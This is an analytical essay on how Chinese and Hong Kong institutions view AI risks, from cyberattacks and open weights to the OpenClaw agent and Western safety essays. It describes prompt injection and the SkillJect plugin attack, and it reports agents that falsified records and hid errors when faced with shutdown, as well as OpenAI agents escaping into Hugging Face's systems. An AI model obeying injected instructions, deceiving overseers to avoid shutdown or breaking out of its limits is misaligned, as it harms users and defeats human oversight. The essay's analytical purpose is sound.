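Part of the problem with AI-generated content is ordinary nuisance. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates part of another CAICT report, which people from the industry and public security ministries helped write. That report describes low-quality AI-generated content as information pollution and cites the news platform Jinri Toutiao, which said it had blocked more than 930,000 pieces of it.

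Western security experts also worry about deepfakes and foreign influence campaigns, but most would not call a chatbot unsafe for criticising the government. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) treats China's political controls on AI as censorship, and it is right about a large part of them. A forged video of a bank collapsing could cause a panic in any country, whereas an accurate account of the 1989 killings in Beijing endangers only the Party's authority. Chinese regulators put both under *anquan*, so the prominence of "content" in their rankings doesn't show how much they worry about deception.

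### Cyberattacks

Chinese officials, engineers and companies agree most about the danger of cyberattacks. Zhao Zhiguo of the Internet Society of China argued at a Beijing conference covered by China Daily (2025) that AI increases the advantage attackers already have over defenders, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw while a defender has to protect everything.

Han Honggui, a computer science dean at Beijing University of Technology, gave a more technical explanation in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Many defences compare incoming files with a database of known malicious programs, but AI can keep rewriting a program until it matches nothing in the database. Attacks can also spread across networks from a single compromised machine, while defences are often disconnected from one another. Han mostly proposed better defences, including some that use AI,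 and said much less about restricting the models that attackers use.

Expert opinion has had to change quickly. In late 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions tested seven leading models on PACEbench, a set of exercises with several computers and real defences. The models solved some simple tasks, but none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that such models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. Less than a year later, Chen wrote about a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and a new phase of "AI versus AI".

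The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) shares this concern, and warned in June 2026 that frontier AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin notes that reports of software flaws have since reached record levels without a proportionate rise in attacks. Chen and the Five Eyes were therefore mostly warning about what models make possible, which is a good reason to strengthen defences but doesn't show that a wave of attacks has begun.

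### Chemical and biological misuse

Chinese institutions have been less consistent about weapons. CAICT's November 2025 report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, even though CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed these dangers in public. Three days later, the central government published a white paper on arms control that called the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses "increasingly prominent". The white paper did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear and biological weapons. AI Safety in China suggests that the white paper may have highlighted chemicals because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on the subject with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

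Individual scholars have said more about biology. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that someone could remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and then use it to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. She pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding way to check whether countries comply. In his December lecture, Zhang Ya-Qin said the threat from all four types of weapon had risen from low to medium.

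Specialised models raise a separate problem. Researchers from Peking University and other institutions in China and the United States tested AI that designs proteins, using 429 known toxins and viral proteins. They got around the safety measures in up to 70% of attempts. That is a serious failure of the safeguards, but a protein sequence is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to make the protein and deliver it.

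American companies rank biological risks near the top of their lists of AI dangers more consistently than Chinese institutions do.

### OpenClaw and other agents

Early in 2026, many people in China began using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on a user's computer and work with files, messages and online accounts. This access lets it do useful chores, but it also means that a mistake or a successful attack can do far more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot.

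Three Chinese agencies warned about the AI agent OpenClaw, each emphasising the danger it already dealt with. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, listed four problems: hidden instructions on web pages, agents misunderstanding what users wanted, malicious plugins and known software flaws. A week later, the Ministry of State Security added in its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (OpenClaw's mascot is a lobster) that the agent could spread misinformation.

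In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will process. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden text instructing the agent to send private files to a certain address. The model processes the user's request and the page as one stream of text and may not reliably separate the user's instructions from the attacker's. If it follows the attacker's, it leaks the files without anyone having broken into the computer.

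Malicious plugins can be even harder to spot. In an experiment called SkillJect, researchers hid harmful code in a plugin's helper files and wrote harmless-looking instructions that led the agent to run it. The attack worked 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% when the instructions were more obvious, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

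The warnings reached a wide audience. A topic about the state security ministry's manual drew more than a million views on the social platform RedNote, and people forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide to using OpenClaw, from installation to removal. The AI Industry Alliance, which had already persuaded 13 companies to sign commitments on agent safety, focused on the cloud providers that host the agents. This was sensible because a few cloud companies can change the default settings for many users.

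TC260 followed with a 90-page report on agents in general. It identified 11 threats to the way agents perceive, plan, remember and act, and proposed eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data, tools used without permission, and one failure setting off others. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines also name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave users with the final say over an agent's decisions.

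OpenClaw shows a weakness in CAICT's ranking. CAICT put loss of control fairly low because it associated it with AGI, but a much weaker agent can also do things its user can't stop in time. Limits on what an agent may do and ways to interrupt it help in both cases, but they may not be enough for an agent that deceives people. In another Chinese study of ten leading models, some agents falsified records and hid errors when the scenario suggested they might be shut down. The researchers designed the scenarios to elicit such behavior, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

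Western security researchers worry about prompt injection and malicious plugins for the same reasons. The Chinese government's response was unusual mainly because so many agencies issued advice on one program within a few weeks.

### Closed American models and foreign dependence

In his September article, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of the new hacking abilities. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find many flaws quickly, link them into a route of attack and carry out complex hacking tasks. He saw this as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, but did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

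The concern is partly about who finds a flaw first. A power company can fix a weakness in its software if it learns of the problem before an attacker does. But if only an American laboratory and its chosen partners have the best tool for finding flaws, a Chinese power company has to hope that they report what they find and don't keep it for an attack. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Beijing may see a model that Anthropic restricts for safety as a rival's weapon.

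This way of thinking makes another country's lead a safety problem. China and everyone else gain when American companies slow down if the main danger is that AI escapes human control. But if the main danger is an American attack, China has a reason to catch up, even if that means being less cautious. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the abilities of models like Mythos have prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. American officials can then cite those versions as a reason to move faster.

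Chen's concern is reasonable, but his account is one-sided. He didn't mention China's own offensive hacking, which Beijing routinely denies despite findings by Western researchers. When American models find flaws in widely used software, that can protect Chinese users too, if the software's makers issue fixes and users install them. The American lead in finding flaws may also be small. RANE described Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, as nearly as good at this as Mythos.

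Chinese scholars worry about dependence on foreign AI even when nobody attacks. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) summarise an argument by the legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei that a Chinese bank relying on a closed American model sends data abroad, can't inspect the system and may lose access whenever the provider chooses. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country and allow oversight, but the provider could still cut the bank off. If the bank has the weights, it can run the model on its own machines indefinitely.

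American security analysts such as Remler have the same fear in reverse, though neither side seems as troubled when other countries depend on it.

### The argument over open weights

Publishing weights fits Chen's case against "closed-source ecosystems", and Chinese developers have promoted it partly as a defensive measure. Security teams can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and use it on sensitive data without sending anything to its maker. The best example comes from Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into its systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion after finding more restricted American models less useful. According to Lawfare, the company said this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

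Supporters of open release also want to widen access, since free weights help developers in poorer countries who can't pay for American services. Zhang Huibin argues that China would gain too, because countries that adopt its models will also come to accept its technical standards. He calls this approach "using technology to carry rules". China's shortage of computing power is another motive. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power, and open release allows developers elsewhere to help improve Chinese models. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to models whose weights they have.

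The case against open weights is that nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the problem of recall in May 2026 at a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court, though he also described open weights as infrastructure with implications for national sovereignty. The second CAICT report gives the example of KawaiiGPT, a tool for cybercriminals that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025 and took less than five minutes to install. ChinAI cites an analysis that found the tool technically underwhelming, so KawaiiGPT is better evidence of how easily such programs spread than of how much harm they do.

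A senior engineer at Zhipu AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of its largest models adds little risk for China. He argued that few people have enough computing power to run the models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. His argument leaves out criminals, who can rent computers or use smaller versions.

Researchers at South China University of Technology are working on a technical defense against attackers who retrain published models to be harmful. They train a model to answer dangerous requests with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks how to build a bomb. If an attacker then retrains the model, it loses much of its general ability to follow instructions. The method did better than others in their tests, but attackers can keep trying for years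 once a model is published.

Most of the legal scholars who want controls would apply them only to the riskiest models. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese legal experts and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek noted that China's rules exempt open-source release, but recommended "a more cautious approach" for frontier models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University thought that open models did not yet urgently need regulation, but that a jump in ability could quickly change this. They wanted a permanent centre to assess each model's abilities and how widely it could spread. Huang Li, another scholar, would ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find software flaws. This ban would probably cover GLM-5.3 if applied strictly.

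At the court's meeting, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting models into three levels. Developers would register basic models, submit strategic ones to security assessments and export controls, and generally keep the most sensitive ones closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a Western report, also recommends a tiered approach, but it would base openness on evidence that developers can control the risks. Chen Bing's levels depend largely on how important a technology is to the state, so he might keep a very safe model closed if it gave China a military advantage, even if the report's approach would allow its release.

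### How officials weighed openness in 2026

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials also considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence. Ten days later, Xi told WAIC to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) points out that he warned about AI's risks in the same speech. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 before the end of the month.

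Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider releasing Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 an unacceptable risk. That seems right, though officials may have accepted the risk because of what China gained, or because they could not assess it quickly.

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them involving AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to stop misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. It also said they did not target any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes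 Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licences. Companies had to register certain transfers immediately, without waiting for the public consultation to end on 15 November. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. Concordia AI told its readers that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

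Exempting online services makes some sense for safety, because a company that runs a model itself can watch for abuse and block users. But the draft sets export rules, which would not by themselves stop a Chinese criminal from using a model released within China. They would also do nothing about weights already in circulation. The draft is therefore better suited to keeping valuable technology under state supervision than to preventing misuse in general, although it could do some of both.

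Western experts are divided over open weights too. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) accepts that users can often remove safeguards easily, but argues that the United States should build safer open models so that it doesn't leave the field to China. It cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. The Lawfare article opposes an American ban on foreign open-weight models, partly because they are useful for defence. It also suggests that once such models become good enough at hacking, neither government will want everyone to have them.

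## How the discussion in Hong Kong differs from the mainland's

A few academics in Hong Kong have written or spoken publicly about catastrophic AI risk, but there is little sign that they debate it with one another, and several have close ties to a Western safety organisation. The city's officials and university leaders mostly talk about law, education and useful applications. The evidence for all of this is very limited, consisting mainly of opinion articles, short professional profiles, welcome speeches and conference programmes. None of the surveys of Chinese or Asian researchers gives a separate figure for Hong Kong.

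### What sets the city apart

No company in Hong Kong trains models that compete with the best from the mainland or the United States. The city's own large language model, HKGAI V1, builds on DeepSeek's work. *Codebreakers of tomorrow* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports that about 70 government departments were testing it, with some 20,000 staff taking part by June 2025. People in Hong Kong therefore deal with AI mostly as users, buyers, teachers and lawyers. Nobody there has to decide whether to release a model like GLM-5.3, and the local authorities have no frontier developer to inspect.

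Hong Kong has its own common-law courts and writes its own AI rules. Its universities employ many foreigners and publish largely in English, which makes their work easy for outsiders to find. But foreign academics are not typical of the people in the city who work on AI. Lu and Zhang report that about 90% of recent doctoral students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) came from the mainland, and that some of the university's graduates helped build DeepSeek's models. Those graduates probably have more influence on frontier AI than any philosopher in Hong Kong, but they have said much less about it in public.

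Researchers in Hong Kong also seem to have more room to warn about how governments could use AI. Abeer Sharma of the University of Hong Kong (HKU), in an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, warned that badly designed superintelligence could threaten humanity, and also that governments could use AI for surveillance and to suppress dissent. Leading mainland scientists often warn publicly about the danger from superintelligence, but seldom about these uses by governments.

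Public discussion in Hong Kong also has limits. The news site Hong Kong Free Press prints a notice under its opinion articles saying that they aim to suggest changes by legal means, not to stir up hatred of the authorities. The notice suggests that the site's editors don't feel entirely safe publishing criticism.

### A landslide office for AI

The fullest local proposal for controlling advanced AI appeared on that site in July 2023. It was by Nate Sharadin, who taught philosophy at HKU and was also a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, the American organisation behind the one-sentence statement on extinction. He started from a recent case in which researchers in Switzerland and the United States had connected a language model to chemistry tools. The resulting program could plan the synthesis of chemical compounds on its own, and the researchers had published its basic code. Sharadin pointed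 out that chemical compounds include the nerve agents VX and sarin.

Sharadin modelled his remedy on Hong Kong's response to landslides. In June 1972, after two decades of rapid building on the hillsides, landslides killed more than 150 people. The government took expert advice and created what is now the Geotechnical Engineering Office, which other cities consult about slope safety. He wanted a "Sociotechnical Engineering Office" to do similar work for AI. Developers would have to register models with certain abilities, as landowners register slopes. Inspectors would examine the models, and owners and developers would be liable for harm caused by negligence.

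This argument suits a Hong Kong audience because it shows that the city has already accepted strict technical oversight of a profitable industry. But a slope stays in place, so an inspector can examine it before anyone builds on it, while the most capable AI models are already trained when they arrive from Hangzhou, Beijing or California. A local office could stop a bank or a hospital from using a model, and could make the bank pay for an accident, but it would have no say over how the developer trained the model, and it could do even less about open-weight models.

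Sharadin is also unclear about how independent the office would be. He called for a "strong, independent" system with rigorous enforcement, yet he described an office of civil servants, scientists and engineers who would advise the government. An advisory office may work for slope safety, since no government wants landslides, but Hong Kong's government promotes AI and pays for its own model, so it has more reason to ignore advice to slow down.

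Three years later the government chose a weaker option. *普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (Hong Kong Information Services Department, 2026) describes a plan to place an AI commissioner inside the Digital Policy Office to help other departments carry out policy under the city's second-highest official.

### Philosophers and computer scientists

Academic interest in catastrophic risk in Hong Kong predates ChatGPT. In January 2022, Lingnan University's philosophy department opened a centre to study pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and "poorly implemented artificial intelligence". The university's *LU establishes Asia’s first Catastrophic Risk Centre* (2022) describes it as the first of its kind in Asia.

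The largest group of scholars with a declared interest in the subject is at HKU. In *Philosophy of AI*, Herman Cappelen lists two of his papers on existential risk. "AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?", which he wrote with Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. "AI Survival Stories", which he wrote with Hawthorne and his HKU colleague Simon Goldstein, classifies existential risks.

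Goldstein worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, before joining HKU. Frank Hong, a postdoctoral researcher in HKU's AI&Humanity Lab, has held a fellowship there, according to the university, and Sharadin is also connected to the center. Their arguments may be just as good despite these ties, but they are better evidence of the Western debate's reach than of what people in Hong Kong think. In April 2024, Hong chaired a talk on what to do about catastrophic AI risk by another visiting speaker, Seth Lazar of the Australian National University.

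Philosophers in Hong Kong have also questioned the debate's vocabulary. At a University of Hong Kong conference in April 2026, Cappelen, his colleague Rachel Sterken, Jiji Zhang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Mathias Risse of Harvard discussed whether words such as "agent", "intelligence" and "trustworthiness" bring in assumptions from human psychology that don't fit AI. According to the university's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026*, the panel worried that treating AI as either human-like or purely mechanical could distort law and policy.

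How courts and regulators think of AI agents matters for loss of control. A court that sees an agent as something like an employee with a mind of its own may let the company that deployed it escape blame too easily, and regulators who see it as a mere tool may not prepare for it to do things nobody asked for. Mainland scientists who warn about machine "consciousness" would benefit from the same scrutiny.

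The few computer scientists on record sound more like Tsinghua's Zhang Bo. In another undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, Pingchuan Ma of HKUST wrote that AI's unsolved problems could mislead people and cause catastrophic decisions, and that the abuse of unreliable techniques could become an existential risk. These dangers, as Ma describes them, don't depend on AI having goals of its own.

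Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar at HKUST who studied interpretability, told Sixth Tone for *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he had not found enough funding, especially from industry. He said that many researchers relied on their own motivation and spare time, and that people needed to know safety work "won't hold their careers back".

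Fu was talking about Chinese researchers in general, so his account doesn't show that Hong Kong funds safety research less than the mainland does. It is also almost three years old. But money has been available for applied AI in the city. In March 2025 a charitable foundation and a property developer gave HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to the centre that builds HKGAI V1, and the government has a HK$10 billion scheme for turning research into products.

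Some newer work is closer to Hong Kong's interests. In late November 2026, Lingnan co-hosted a workshop on autonomous AI, accountability and human oversight, and more than 150 people registered. Asia Research News' *Four universities co-host International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance* (2026) also reports that Lingnan plans an institute to track the economic activities of autonomous AI and their effect on financial markets. If trading agents acted faster than anyone could supervise them, that would be a small but real loss of control, and Hong Kong is a sensible place to study it because it is a financial centre.

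### What university leaders and officials say

Harry Shum (Shum Heung-yeung), a computer scientist and former Microsoft executive, chairs HKUST's council. According to HKUST, he told a forum at the university in December 2023 that researchers were trying to match human abilities in a wide range of tasks, and that it was equally important to consider AI's "societal repercussions" and establish guiding principles. Three years later, at another edition of the forum, he said the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do. Xinhua's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026) reports that he wanted clear laws, responsibilities and practical standards. He does not mention catastrophe in either account.

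Guo Yike, HKUST's provost, leads the HKGAI project. In a July 2025 interview with Lu and Zhang, he talked about giving the project's model a "Hong Kong character", getting permission to use data, and finding enough computing power. He rejected the idea that AI has one best path of development, which he thinks feeds unhelpful talk of rivalry. In the same article, Yang Hongxia of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University described a platform on which hospitals and other institutions could combine specialised models without sharing their data. She said that problems in generative AI are best solved by involving more people, "not by restricting access to a very few people".

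Yang was discussing errors in specialised fields, not weapons or rogue agents. Her approach is still in tension with Sharadin's, because models that many institutions can recombine would be harder for an inspector to track.

The remarks by Shum, Guo and Yang do not show that any of them dismisses catastrophic risk. A welcome speech has to please the whole audience, and an interview about a product is unlikely to cover extinction. Vague reassurance is also weak evidence of a speaker's views. At the April conference, HKU's president, Zhang Xiang, hoped that AI would develop in a "safe, controllable, and beneficial manner", according to the University of Hong Kong. That phrase could refer to anything from chatbots to superintelligence.

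On loss of control, the mainland's internet regulator has gone further than Hong Kong's government. The city's annual policy address, on 16 September 2026, set out seven areas of AI risk, including AI-assisted crime (such as deepfakes and financial fraud), the protection of children, legal liability for accidents, lost jobs and guidelines for managing AI agents. Loss of control is not on the list, though the agent guidelines might cover some of it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) named loss of control as a core risk that same month.

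The difference makes sense because Hong Kong has no frontier developer, so it needs rules about who pays when something goes wrong more than it needs rules about training. The justice secretary, Paul Lam, told the HKUST forum that by December an interdepartmental group had made a first review of more than 600 existing laws. Jiemian's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规，已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026) reports that the government is considering new legislation and that the Law Reform Commission will study crimes committed with AI. Clear liability rules could also discourage companies from deploying an agent they can't control, even if the lawmakers had more ordinary accidents in mind.

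### A place for Chinese and American experts to meet

The most common idea about frontier risk in Hong Kong is that the city should host people from elsewhere to discuss it. *How Hong Kong can play a role in preventing AI Armageddon*, an undated opinion article in the South China Morning Post, imagined a self-aware AI that improves itself and can control everything connected to the internet. It said that international control would be hard to achieve but worth attempting, and that Hong Kong's universities could contribute.

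*Hong Kong Can Serve as a Critical Site for Sino-American AI Engagement* (2024), by the HKU philosopher Brian Wong, argued that official Sino-American talks needed support from academics, lawyers and entrepreneurs. Wong would leave out advanced chips, military strategy and intelligence work, where he saw no chance of agreement. The remaining subjects would include keeping human commanders in charge of decisions in war and making sure that models trained in one country aren't prejudiced against the other. He thought Hong Kong suited such talks because it is part of China but has more freedom than the mainland and more internationally oriented laws on information and business.

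Wong admitted that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Hong Kong and that some technology companies doubted they could operate freely there. He proposed that American AI companies open research offices in the city in exchange for access to the market of the Greater Bay Area, which joins Hong Kong and Macau to nearby mainland cities. But most of that market is on the mainland, where the central government decides who may offer a chatbot, so Hong Kong's government can't promise access to it.

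The best evidence for the idea is the December 2023 forum that HKUST ran with Tsinghua. The programme (HKUST, 2023) lists a three-hour session on frontier AI safety on the second afternoon and a half-hour video talk by Yoshua Bengio on frontier risk. In the session, speakers from Anthropic, xAI and a Washington think tank joined Zhou Bowen and other mainland experts to discuss how to test models, whether to release the most capable ones openly, and how much to spend on alignment. Concordia AI reports that they agreed frontier risks could not be ignored even if they were speculative.

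Concordia AI also organised the session. Only two of its 13 speakers, Fu Jie and Angela Zhang, worked in Hong Kong. Zhang, then a legal scholar at HKU, warned that geopolitical tension was leading countries to regulate AI too little. By April 2026 she had moved to the University of Southern California.

The HKU conference that month was larger, with 38 speakers and more than 400 participants, but none of its 11 sessions was about frontier risk, while three were about education. Americans and mainlanders did meet there, though no current employee of an American AI developer spoke. Wong chaired a conversation between Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Mark Wu of Harvard and the podcast host Kaiser Kuo about why AI governance should not be limited to controlling frontier models. A panel on geopolitics, which included people from Alibaba and BAAI, discussed whether shared risks could push rivals to cooperate.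 HKU's summaries never mention loss of control or extinction, although they may leave out passing remarks. Cappelen, who has written about existential risk, spoke about concepts and chaired a discussion of education.

The forum that HKUST held with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore on 2 December 2026 seems to have been similar. It had four panels and two main dialogues, one on global AI governance and the other on AI literacy and cognitive development. *"2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛"在香港举行* (2026), a People's Daily report, lists the forum's subjects as governance, law, education and children's welfare. It says the dialogue speakers came from the mainland, Singapore, Britain and international organisations, and mentions no Americans. A panel may have touched on frontier risk, but neither this report nor Xinhua's says so. Both quote Lam and Shum praising Hong Kong as a platform for global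 discussion.

Mainland bodies also hold AI events in Hong Kong. In April 2026, the national computer emergency response centre and two other mainland organisations held a forum there on AI *anquan*, China Daily (2026) reported. The agenda included AI agents and version 2.0 of the mainland's AI safety framework, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

People who want to discuss extreme risk can meet outside Hong Kong. None of the five International Dialogues on AI Safety took place there. The forum that Tsinghua brought to HKUST also moves around, and Tsinghua University's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* shows that it met in Melbourne that year. Hong Kong is a convenient place for Chinese and American experts to meet, but in 2023 frontier risk was on the programme only because an organisation from Beijing put it there.

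## How the Chinese debate compares with the Western one

Chinese and Western experts who fear advanced AI describe much the same dangers. They disagree more about the remedy, especially whether the country that is behind should slow down because the leading companies ask it to. The two debates are hard to compare fairly because researchers have mostly compared published work, and authors in China have to leave out things that Western authors can print.

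### Similar warnings from both countries

The most direct comparison is the 2024 collection by Wasil and Durgin. They first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find related terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured statements by officials, senior academics and people likely to advise officials. On the American side, they concentrated on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

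The shared concerns appear in official documents as well as scientists' speeches. In its standard for generative AI, TC260 tells companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Four American senators wrote that advanced AI could one day help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Contrary to the usual stereotype, in these two documents the Chinese regulators worry about what a model might do, while the Americans worry about how people might use it.

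The differences were mostly political. The same Chinese standard requires companies to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day, and Wasil and Durgin found nothing like this in the American material. China's government wanted a global AI body within the United Nations and access to the technology for every country, while an American bill proposed setting standards with "like-minded countries". Wasil and Durgin noted that China had announced no plans for an AI safety institute, but that difference has shrunk since CnAISDA launched in 2025.

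Because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection can't show how common such views are. If 60% of experts in one country feared extinction and only 5% did in the other, a search for fearful statements could still fill two similar pages from each country. To compare the countries properly, someone would have to choose the experts before reading what they had said, then count those who disagreed or never mentioned the subject. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that their method was subjective. Their collection still supports the narrower but useful conclusion that an American who raises self-replication or an intelligence explosion with Chinese officials can expect some of their advisers to know the idea already.

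### What Chinese readers see of Western essays

Some of that familiarity comes from Chinese technology media. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, analysed 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligence within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" calls on the United States to protect its lead with a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter each other from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, presents a scenario in which the United States and China race each other. "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences, and treats the Chinese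 Communist Party as a grave threat.

Duff found more than 20 Chinese articles each on the last two, 13 on Aschenbrenner's essay and six on "Superintelligence Strategy". Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. About 85% took no position on what the essay said. AI Era, an influential WeChat account, gave a faithful and rather breathless summary of Amodei's essay and called him "gentle and elegant".

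Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60% among sources on "AI 2027" and 18%, or about four articles, among those on Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that left out the paragraph singling out the Chinese Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

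An earlier study that Duff cites looked at nine Chinese items from the first days after "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025. The most prominent was an AI Era article that Sina Finance and the state-backed site The Paper republished within a day. Its timeline left out everything about China, including the part of the scenario where Chinese intelligence steals an American model. A blog post that presented the report as science fiction kept the theft, the race and even Taiwan, but had only 24 views two weeks later. Someone else posted a subtitled interview with two of the report's authors on the video site Bilibili and stopped before the sections on China and on AI that turns against its makers.

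Nobody outside these outlets knows who decided on each cut. Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably did, because all four essays are freely accessible in mainland China and some outlets discussed the sensitive parts. He adds that readers may care more about new technology than about geopolitics. But editors also have reason to fear deletion. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* reported in February 2025 that a WeChat translation of an interview with Amodei, which included his remarks on authoritarianism, had disappeared, while other translations with the same passage stayed up. Because editors can't predict what will be deleted, cutting a sensitive passage is the safe choice even if no official asks for it.

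Duff calls the pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is a stronger claim than his figures support. A neutral summary shows that an editor expected the subject to interest readers and thought it was safe to publish, but not that the editor or anyone else agreed with the essay. An essay about the end of the world attracts clicks whether or not people believe it. Duff's sample also includes only sources that covered the essays, so it can't show how many outlets ignored them.

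Comments, which are better evidence of opinion, were mixed. In a discussion of "AI 2027" on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, some users took the forecast seriously, partly because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before. Others called it half science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China. Another Zhihu user, quoted by Duff, compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

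Even a reader who agreed with one of the edited versions would have agreed with something the author didn't quite write. Someone who liked Amodei's warning without the paragraph on the Party, for example, had not yet had to consider what he wanted done about China. Diplomats can still assume, as Duff suggests, that technically informed Chinese participants know the basic Western arguments, since people can know an argument well without accepting it.

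### The reaction to Anthropic's call to slow down

Chinese readers soon heard much more about the part that editors had cut. In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should stop making it easier for China to catch up. The following month, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it proposed tougher measures instead of dialogue. Some Western readers disliked it too. Jeffrey Ding compared the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

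Amodei's essay of 12 September therefore reached an audience that already had reasons to distrust him. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he called for a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's outputs. He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, but wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

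The Global Times, a nationalist state tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), said the real aim was to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A separate news article in the paper said the essay mentioned China 12 times. The tabloid's coverage focused on China, whereas Chinese outlets reporting Amodei's warning in January had mostly left China out.

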